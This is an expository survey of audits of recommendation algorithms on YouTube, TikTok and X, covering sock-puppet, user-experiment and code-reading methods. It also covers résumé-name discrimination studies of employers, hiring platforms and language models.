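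The baseline gap α was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. These gaps are modest, since the standard deviation of the partisan scores was 0.08. But each far-right video in the history added 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 of them added 0.04 to 0.06. For centrist viewers, the four paths barely differed. The gap hardly changed with t, which is evidence against a gradual slide towards extremes. An experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

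Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested what happens when a viewer's taste changes. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then watched videos from a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations matched those of a centrist viewer. A few far-right videos remained on the homepage even after 90.

This is the best evidence on Tufekci's claim, because it compares the recommended path with the path a real person took. On average, following YouTube's recommendations led to less partisan viewing. But the design has limits. The real person also saw YouTube's recommendations, and earlier ones may have helped form the taste that the bots copied. Real viewers also choose among recommendations. If two of 20 suggested videos are far-right, a far-right viewer may click on exactly those two, while a bot picking at random usually misses them. The experiment also compressed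 months of viewing into two or three days.

### Where the findings really conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because researchers asked different questions. YouTube recommends more partisan videos to sock puppets trained on partisan videos. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern among real viewers, with about half of the recommendations beside alternative videos leading to other alternative or extremist videos. These findings are compatible with the counterfactual result, because a recommender can offer many partisan videos to someone who would otherwise have watched even more.

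In the audit with 100,000 sock puppets, recommendations matched the bot's politics most closely on the homepage, but in the audit with counterfactual bots, the homepage was more moderate than the sidebar. The sock puppets had no Google accounts and artificially pure watch histories, while the counterfactual bots were logged in and copied real people. Login status may explain the conflict, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in preliminary tests that YouTube treats logged-out browsing differently.

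The studies also disagree about whether milder channels lead viewers to extreme ones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues saw commenters move from milder channels to the Alt-right, but the browsing records gave no clear evidence that similar channels acted as a gateway. Commenters are a small and unusually committed part of the audience, so their movements may not represent those of viewers in general.

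The 2019 changes cannot easily explain all of this, because most of the browsing records came from before or during the changes and already showed no drift within a sitting. The records do not rule out a stronger effect on a small number of people, which is what the early personal accounts described.

Tufekci's claim also implies that the videos change people's opinions, which audits with bots cannot test. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested this in experiments with people and found that brief exposure had limited effects. The experiments do not show what years of viewing might do.

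### Newer audits of YouTube and TikTok

Recent audits of YouTube have moved beyond American politics. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), bots with no history opened a random video in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, let autoplay choose the next four and recorded 20 recommendations at each step. This design can show which sources YouTube promotes to a new user, but the data were four years old at publication. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examines whether YouTube prioritises colonial content in Kyrgyzstan, using computers in the country and browsers set to Kyrgyz.

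*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sets out a test of whether reading political news on other sites changes YouTube's homepage. If it does, a viewer's habits elsewhere could shape both what YouTube recommends and what the viewer watches, which would make the two harder to separate.

Some audits of short-video feeds have found that recommendations move away from politics. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) studied videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's 2024 election. Its simulated viewers soon received entertainment and other non-political videos instead, according to Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*.

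Pecher and colleagues ran 68 TikTok accounts through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model decided which videos each account would watch and like. In one test, eight accounts per topic first watched 25 videos on a polarising subject, then spent 15 days responding equally to that subject and to cooking. Over those 15 days, the climate change accounts encountered a total of six videos on their subject, compared with 126 for vaccines, 735 for flat-earth theories and 5,117 for US politics. Cooking eventually took over the feeds of all but the politics accounts. TikTok may suppress subjects prone to misinformation, or it may have fewer popular videos about them, and the audit cannot fully distinguish between these explanations.

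Accounts that favoured one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side. Four accounts that liked both sides received mostly left-leaning videos, roughly 85% at the start and 90% at the end. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that TikTok leaned right during the 2024 election, even for accounts trained on left-leaning videos. The two audits took place more than a year apart, under different presidents, and four accounts are too few to establish a general lean.

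### Repeating an audit

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat two earlier audits of what drives TikTok's recommendations. The attempt took about nine person-months. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. The original bots had looked for videos about a sports event that was long over. TikTok had changed its page layout and now inserted an advertisement about once every four videos. It banned five of the bots during the audit and 15 more afterwards.

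Two identical accounts now received feeds that were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the earlier audit, so the noise was much greater. The earlier studies had found that following a creator had the strongest effect on later recommendations, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer did. However, when they requested the accounts' data under EU privacy law, most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok may never have registered them, in which case the audit could have underestimated their effect.

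*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that passively watching partisan videos did not produce meaningful political personalisation, so its bots also had to search for political content.

The choice of measure also affected the results. Location had a very large effect when Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in different countries by the exact share of hashtags their videos had in common, but a much smaller one when they counted any single shared or partly matching hashtag as a match. They published their code and data because researchers need a record of the videos an earlier audit encountered to tell whether the algorithm has changed or only the supply of videos.

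## The feed on X, studied by four methods

Auditors of YouTube had to construct a baseline to compare its recommendations with. Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023, already has one, because users can switch between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of the newest posts from the accounts they follow. Researchers can therefore measure amplification, the extra exposure that ranking gives to some posts over the chronological feed. They have done so with the company's own experiment, with real users and with simulated users, and others have read the source code to look for causes.

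The chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it favours accounts that post often. It also depends on whom a person follows, which the ranked feed may have influenced.

### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter began ranking its feed by machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological feed. This control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared this group with a 4% sample of the other users. The researchers worked for Twitter or consulted for it.

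They counted a person as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on that person's screen for half a second. For any set of tweets, such as all those by one party's legislators,

amplification = (R₁ / N₁) / (R₀ / N₀) − 1,

where R₁ is the number of people reached among the N₁ with the ranked feed, and R₀ is the number reached among the N₀ with the chronological feed. If a party reaches 30% of people with the ranked feed and 20% of people with the chronological one, its amplification is 50%.

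The team applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased every major party's reach. In six countries it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. Amplification was 167% for Canada's Conservatives and 43% for its Liberals; in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference was statistically significant in every country except Germany. Britain's Conservatives were in power and Canada's were in opposition, so ranking did not simply favour governments.

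The amplification of individual politicians had no significant link to their party. The two results are compatible because a party's reach counts each person once. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 of every 1,000 people on the chronological feed, with no overlap, and 200 on the ranked feed, so each has an amplification of 100%. If the ranked feed shows them to different people, the party's reach rises from 200 to 400, and its amplification is also 100%. But if both reach the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is 0%. Ranking therefore increased the number of people who saw at least one right-wing tweet, but the typical right-wing politician did not gain measurably more than a left-wing one.

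Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country. For American news, the results depended on who rated the outlets. With ratings from AllSides, ranking amplified the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With ratings from Ad Fontes, amplification was low for the partisan left, at 10.5%. Neutral outlets also gained less, and the remaining categories differed little from one another.

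Ranking affected both groups despite random assignment, because people in the control group still saw what users of the ranked feed chose to share. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the measured differences. Twitter also used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years in response to the experiment's results.

The experiment does not identify the cause. If right-wing parties wrote tweets that drew more replies, a system that ranks by predicted engagement would have spread those tweets further even without any rule about politics.

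### What users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied what tweets are like and whether people want to see them, which reach does not measure. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they surveyed 806 American users in February 2023, a few months after the sale. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a mixed order. Comparing the two sets holds constant whom each person follows, which earlier studies of emotional tweets and engagement had not done.

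The table gives the average rating in the ranked feed minus the average in the chronological feed, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
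| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. In Milli and colleagues' study, participants only slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets to those in the chronological feed overall, and they liked its political tweets less. People may spend more time on a feed whose political content they would rather not have.

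The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, using the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about 20. It contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, the simulated feed had much less hostility and did not show readers more of their own side. These results provide little evidence of what a platform could do with its full supply of tweets, because the researchers had only about 20 per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm.

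The participants were younger than American Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. When Milli's team had GPT-4 label the tweets instead, the results were in the same direction, so participants' own biases probably do not explain the findings. Paul Bouchaud and colleagues' crowdsourced audit from the same period also found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reuses Milli's data to study which kinds of account gain visibility.

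### Switching real users between feeds

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether the feed changes users' politics, which is harder than changing how they feel after one tweet. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

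| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

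Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on all four outcomes, while switching it off had no significant effect on any. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on shifted people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). The interval for switching it off was roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out an equally large shift back. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

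Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. Afterwards, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it introduced, so their feed changes less than one might expect. This would also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

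The experiment also can't rule out that the results reflect differences between the users of the two feeds. It chose at random who switched, but people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those on the chronological feed were older, more often white and more likely to have gone to college. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the results, but users who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't capture, such as a wish for control. A cleaner test would assign feeds at random to people opening their first account.

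The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. About 85% of participants said they had always or mostly kept to their assigned feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared participants by assigned feed, whether or not they had kept to it, which tends to make effects look smaller.

### Reordering the posts

Switching feeds changes everything at once, including the amount of entertainment and news. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed one kind of content and left the rest of X's ranking alone. Their browser extension intercepted the ranked feed of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024 and sent the posts to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other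 party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw.

After three days without any change, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. A week later, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did (−4.8 to −0.2). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the national trend. Both intervals only just exclude zero, but ratings collected within the feed during the week differed in the same directions.

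One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more, yet the effects were about the same size. The estimates may be too imprecise to show the true difference. Adding posts may also work differently from removing them, because the researchers added only attacks that matched the participant's own politics.

Gauthier's team found no change in feelings towards the parties after seven weeks, while Piccardi's found one after one week. Both results can be right because Piccardi's browser extension removed nearly all hostile posts, while switching to a chronological feed leaves many in place. Piccardi's experiment shows what changing X's ranking could achieve, but it doesn't measure the effect of the existing ranking.

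### Accounts run by a language model

Recruiting real users is expensive, and researchers cannot assign them a new age or gender. Sock puppets avoid both problems, but their results can be hard to interpret. To test whether X treats older people differently, an auditor might build two accounts, one declaring an age of 55 and the other 25, and have each like what the auditor expects someone of that age to like. If their feeds differ, either the declared age or the likes could be the cause.

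Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, state precisely what such an audit should estimate:

Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here S is a signal visible to the platform, such as declared age, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of it. Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its average over many runs. The behaviour policy π is the rule that determines how an account responds to each post. The policy is the same on both sides, so only the signal can cause a difference.

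The ordinary comparison changes the policy as well, from π₀ to π₁. It can be split into two parts:

E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀] = (E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₁]) + (E[Y | s₀, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀])

The first bracket is the effect of the signal and the second is the effect of behaviour. Suppose 10% of the older account's feed is toxic, compared with 6% of the younger one's. If a third account behaves like the older one but declares an age of 25, and 9% of its feed is toxic, then declared age explains one percentage point of the gap and behaviour explains three. Without the third account, the auditor can measure only the total gap of four points.

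Hannák's team had already separated the two on Google by varying age and gender across accounts that all ran the same searches, so Morosini and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that existing designs fail to do this. But a fixed script suits a search engine better than a feed, where an account has to react to posts nobody can predict.

The new audit therefore used a language model, GPT-4o, to react to posts. The researchers wrote 14 personas, based on census data and a survey-based classification of American political types, and made 80 accounts for each, or 1,120 in all. Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, 20 had a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a different gender. The model received the same persona description for all 80 accounts. X received each account's declared birth date, IP address location and a display name that suggested a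 man or a woman.

The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each browsed for about ten minutes eight times a day, four times on each feed. For every post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

Accounts that follow the same policy can still take different actions. If X shows one account an extra political post and the model clicks "like" on it, the accounts' feeds can drift further apart. The estimate rightly includes this feedback, because a real user's feed would drift in the same way.

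### More toxic and right-leaning posts

Morosini and colleagues measured amplification as the increase in the share of the feed taken up by a given type of post, whereas Huszár's team counted the people reached. Another classifier or a language model labelled the posts.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | 39% (14 to 70) |
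| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | 32% (24 to 42) |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | 14% (9 to 20) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | 23% (16 to 32) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6% (−15 to 2) |

The increase in toxic posts is the largest in relative terms, but it is only about three posts in 200. It occurred only for left-leaning personas, for whom the amplification of toxic posts was 80%, compared with −4% for right-leaning personas. Ranking amplified right-leaning posts by about the same amount for both groups, and it cut left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning personas. These intervals may be too narrow because they rest on only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, regardless of how many accounts each persona had.

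The chronological feed itself contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although most of the personas leaned left. The accounts followed users from X's own page of suggestions, so the platform's choices may already have shaped this baseline. The skew may also reflect when the posts were collected, in the week after a Republican victory. An amplification figure leaves out this skew, whatever its cause, because it measures only the difference from the chronological feed.

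### The effects of age, gender and location

The researchers subtracted each kind of post's share of the chronological feed from its share of the ranked feed. Pooling all the personas, they tested whether this gap changed with three profile signals, across six outcomes. Two of the 18 results were significant at the 5% level. The ranked feed increased the share of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points more for accounts that declared an older age, and increased the share of polarising posts by 1.6 points less for accounts in more urban states.

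With 18 independent tests and no real effects, two or more such results would appear about 23% of the time. Neither result survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. Passing required one p-value below 0.003 or both below 0.006, but they were 0.024 and 0.031.

X may still use age and gender despite these mostly null results. The interval for the effect of a male profile on the share of political posts runs from −1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, which is wide given that ranking itself raised that share by only about 5.4 points. X may also never have inferred gender from the display names, and it may weight profiles differently on accounts older than these.

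An average near zero could hide effects in opposite directions, so the team also tested each persona separately. Of the 14 × 3 × 6 = 252 tests, 26 were significant, where chance alone would produce about 13. Perhaps half of the 26 are therefore false positives, and the data don't show which ones. A newspaper that relied on one of these results to report that X shows more toxic posts to a particular kind of woman might well be wrong.

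Morosini and colleagues rely instead on a joint test, for each outcome, of the hypothesis that all the persona effects are zero. The test rejected that hypothesis for all six outcomes, with p-values from under 0.001 to 0.022. This is reasonable evidence that X responds to profile signals for some personas. They call the analysis exploratory, and each group had only 20 accounts. A follow-up could name three or four of the 26 effects in advance and test only those, with many more accounts.

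The profile tests work even if the language model doesn't behave exactly like a person, because any constant bias cancels out when the two sides are compared. Bias matters more for the amplification figures. If GPT-4o likes angry posts more readily than real users do, X would show the model's accounts more of them. The instructions also pushed the model to act on at least one post in five, while many real users rarely click anything.

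### Reading the code backwards

None of these studies can explain why the feed looks as it does. X has published much of its recommendation code, so Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tried to find out by reading it, a rare kind of audit. The September 2025 release they examined has about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it, setting aside code that the running system would never reach. They sorted the components they found into four levels.

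| Level | What an outsider can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts more than 48 hours old drop out |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | How far posts from strangers move down |
| III. Interface only | That the code calls an outside service, and what comes back | The model that predicts engagement |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" content |

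One of their questions was whether buying a blue checkmark makes a person's posts travel further. Consider a reply by a subscriber, shown to someone who does not follow that subscriber. Its place in the timeline depends on a score:

score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅)

The code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post comes from outside the viewer's network, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply. Each p is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like or a repost, and each w is the weight X gives that action. Both 0.75 factors are defaults that X can override (level II). The published weights all default to zero, which would make every post's score zero, so X must set other values when the system runs.

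The probabilities come from a model called Navi. The code sends Navi a record of the post that includes whether its author has a blue checkmark, and receives 15 numbers in return. Navi itself is not in the release (level III), so readers of the code cannot tell whether the checkmark raises the predictions, lowers them or has no effect.

The code made public in March 2023 multiplied a subscriber's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer has those multipliers, but a model that receives the checkmark as an input could have learned to do the same thing. To test this, Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the author's checkmark switched on and off. Morosini's team made the same kind of comparison using viewers' age and gender.

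They found 13 such dead ends, including the prompts for Grok, X's language model. Grok can label each post as spam, low quality or "slop", terms the code does not define. It can also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that used it. The code can still log how many posts of each kind a user received, but this logging is off by default.

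Old code can also mislead auditors. The release still contains parts of the 2023 system that no longer run, with 36 references to settings that are missing from the release. Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these references as further dead ends if they had not checked whether the system could reach them. Conversely, code that looks active may be switched off at X. Their findings concern only the published code, and they could not confirm that X runs it.

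### Where the findings meet

Ranking favoured the political right in three periods. In 2020, before Musk owned the company, it favoured right-wing legislators. In 2023, conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds of Gauthier's participants and 17.1% of their ranked feeds. The figures for the simulated users of 2024 are similar, and Bekavac and Mayer cite another sock-puppet audit of the 2024 election, which found that the default feed for new accounts leaned right. The change of owner cannot have started the pattern. It may have strengthened it, but nobody has run the same measure before and after the sale.

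The studies disagree about who receives the extra posts. Among Gauthier's Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% on the chronological feed to 9.3% on the ranked one, but among Republicans and independents it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. The simulated left- and right-leaning users showed no such difference. Real Democrats had probably spent years choosing accounts they agreed with. The simulated users had just picked from X's suggestions, so the algorithm had less to change in their chronological feeds.

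Ranking by predicted engagement could explain some of the hostility that Milli's and Morosini's teams found, because it could increase the amount of politics in the feed. Posts in the ranked feeds of Gauthier's participants had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feeds. Piccardi's team found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. More politics cannot be the whole explanation, since Milli's participants saw more anger even when the comparison covered political tweets alone.

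Gauthier's result about followed accounts suggests that the figures from Milli's and Morosini's teams probably understate the algorithm's total effect. Both teams compared the ranked and chronological feeds of the same account. If the ranked feed has already changed whom that account follows, the chronological feed also reflects some of the algorithm's influence, and the comparison misses it. Twitter's control group from 2016, which no outsider can recreate, came closest to avoiding this problem because its members had never had a ranked feed, though they still saw what users with ranked feeds shared.

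Huszár's study covered seven countries, but the other studies with users or accounts cover only the United States, so it is unclear whether X's current feed favours the right anywhere else.

### Newer code

In January 2026, X published the code for a rewritten system in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer analysed only an earlier release. Paul, in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*, puts the new code at about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines. According to PPC Land, an advertising news site, X says in its documentation that it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb. A model based on Grok now uses each user's history of likes, replies and other actions to rank posts.

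A shorter program is not necessarily easier to audit, because rules that an outsider could once have read, such as a multiplier for subscribers, may now exist only as patterns in a trained model. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), xAI's notes on the code, X added a pipeline in May 2026 that outsiders can run from end to end.

On 13 August 2026 X released material that was missing from the older code. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that it includes the working weights for each kind of engagement, the filters that determine which posts are visible, and the ranking model, Phoenix. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, also describes the filters for problematic content. If these reports are right, the release includes, for the new system, several of the things that Bekavac and Mayer could not find in the old one. Their 13 dead ends therefore describe the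 2025 code and are not a current list of what X withholds.

In the August code, copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of liking it. The score multiplies each weight by the probability that the viewer will take that action, so copied links are not necessarily the main influence on the feed. If a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, the like contributes 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 and the link 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02. The same caution applies to the 2023 release, in which a reply that drew a response from the author counted as much as 75 reposts, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

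It is still unclear whether X runs the code it has published. The company made few updates to its first repository, although Musk had promised in 2023 to keep it current. In July 2026 he promised to publish X's entire codebase, but Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Musk also said he would invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

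Independent auditors could attempt part of that check themselves. They could run test accounts on X, give the published model each account's history and the posts X showed it, and see whether the model puts those posts in the same order. They would not know which other posts X had considered, but a close match would still be good evidence that the code is genuine. It would also let auditors test changes to the ranking without waiting for X to make them.

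## The résumé experiment applied to hiring software and language models

Auditors of a feed have to choose a comparison, but a hiring audit has an obvious one, the same application under a different name. Economists used this test on human employers, and researchers now run it on language models that could do an employer's first round of screening.

### The original experiment

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They started from real résumés that job seekers had posted online, swapped the schools and former employers between the two cities, and sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones. They answered most advertisements with two of each kind, and randomly gave one résumé of each kind a Black-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts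 birth certificates, asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that people did not readily identify as Black.

Employers contacted 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white applicant therefore needed to send about 10 résumés to get one reply, and a Black applicant about 15. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. Stronger résumés raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

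In a much larger experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters measured discrimination by individual employers. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, for up to 125 jobs at each. About 24% of applications drew a reply, and Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Because each company received so many applications, the researchers could identify 23 companies that very probably discriminated, which was not possible with the older designs.

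The gaps varied little with which outside firm ran a company's hiring website. Kline and colleagues infer that screening software probably does not explain the differences between companies. Software could still have contributed a similar amount to the gap at every company.

### What else a name signals

An employer who rejects Lakisha may be reacting to an assumed social class as well as to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by comparing each name's callback rate with the share of babies given that name whose mothers had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class, this share should have predicted callbacks within each race, but it did not. Résumés with the name Aisha, for which 77% of mothers had finished high school, got callbacks 2.2% of the time, while those with the name Latonya, for which 31% had, got them 9.1% of the time. But each woman's name appeared on only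 about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

It also used the mothers' actual education, whereas an employer acts on a guess about it. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people for their impressions of 1,000 full names. On average, respondents thought people with Black and Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. Telling respondents that the person had a degree did not remove the difference in perceived class between Black and white names, though specifying a degree from an elite private university made it much smaller.

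Names can signal class as well as race, and choosing names from better-educated families does not separate the two. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was one that highly educated Black mothers more often choose, such as Jalen or Nia. A gap in callbacks therefore shows that employers treat the names differently, but not how much of the difference is due to race alone.

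### Heckman's objection

In *Detecting Discrimination*, the economist James Heckman (1998) argued that an audit can find discrimination where none exists and miss it where it does. This can happen even when employers think the two groups are equally good on average, if they believe that one group varies more than the other in qualities the résumé does not show.

Suppose an employer calls anyone whose total quality probably clears a bar c. The résumé contributes x, and the unseen part averages zero with a standard deviation of σ. If the unseen part follows a normal distribution, the chance of a callback is

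P = 1 − Φ((c − x) / σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Let the bar be 1.3 units above the résumé, with σ = 1 for white applicants and 0.85 for Black applicants. The callback rates are then 9.7% and 6.3%, almost the gap in the original experiment, although the employer applies the same bar to everyone. With a résumé 1.3 units above the bar, the rates are 90.3% and 93.7%, and the audit appears to show discrimination against white applicants.

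Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* introduced a way to estimate the spread of unobserved qualifications in each group. The larger the spread, the less each qualification listed on a résumé affects the chance of a callback. If employers value a listed qualification equally in both groups but it has a weaker effect in one, that group has the larger spread. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, listed qualifications helped Black applicants less, so Neumark estimated a spread 26% larger for them. At callback rates as low as those in the experiment, a larger spread helps applicants, so the original results may have understated discrimination. Neumark's correction raised the gap in callback rates from 3 percentage points to 7.

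That estimate is weak evidence for a larger gap. Its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 15 points, and the difference in spreads was not statistically significant. The correction also assumes that employers value the same qualification equally for Black and white applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that some employers stop reading when they see a Black name. If so, the qualifications have less effect because those employers don't read them, and the correction wrongly counts this as a larger spread.

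Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten studies in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* The housing results held up, but just over half of the labour-market estimates shrank to near zero, lost significance or changed sign. In a Belgian study, the callback rate for applicants with Turkish names was 8 percentage points lower before correction and 4 points higher after it, with an interval from about −9 to 18. The original finding is therefore doubtful, but the interval is too wide to show that Belgian employers treated the two groups equally.

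### Job sites and freelance markets

The first audits of hiring platforms mostly observed rankings. In 2018 Le Chen, Ruijun Ma, Anikó Hannák and Christo Wilson published an audit of the search engines that recruiters use on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. They collected results for 35 job titles in 20 American cities, covering about 855,000 candidates. Controlled tests showed that the sites did not use a candidate's inferred gender directly. Women still ranked slightly lower than men with the same visible qualifications, a gap that a test changing only the name would have missed.

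A year earlier, Hannák, Wilson and others had studied TaskRabbit, where people hire help for errands and repairs, and Fiverr, which sells online services such as design. Across about 13,500 worker profiles, perceived race and gender were correlated with customers' reviews and ratings. On TaskRabbit they were also correlated with search position, though the groups that ranked lower differed between cities. The researchers could not assign race or gender at random, so they could not separate customers' bias from differences in the work. But if customers are biased, any ranking that uses their ratings will reflect that bias.

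### The same résumé in a prompt

To audit a language model, researchers put a name on a résumé and ask the model for a decision, a score or a ranking. They then change the name and ask again, and repeat the test with many résumés, names and jobs. In an early example from 2023, Veldanda and colleagues detected no bias by race or gender in the small number of models they tested, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

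Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair differed only in name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. The table gives the results for nine of the models.

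| Model | Callback rate for white names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) |

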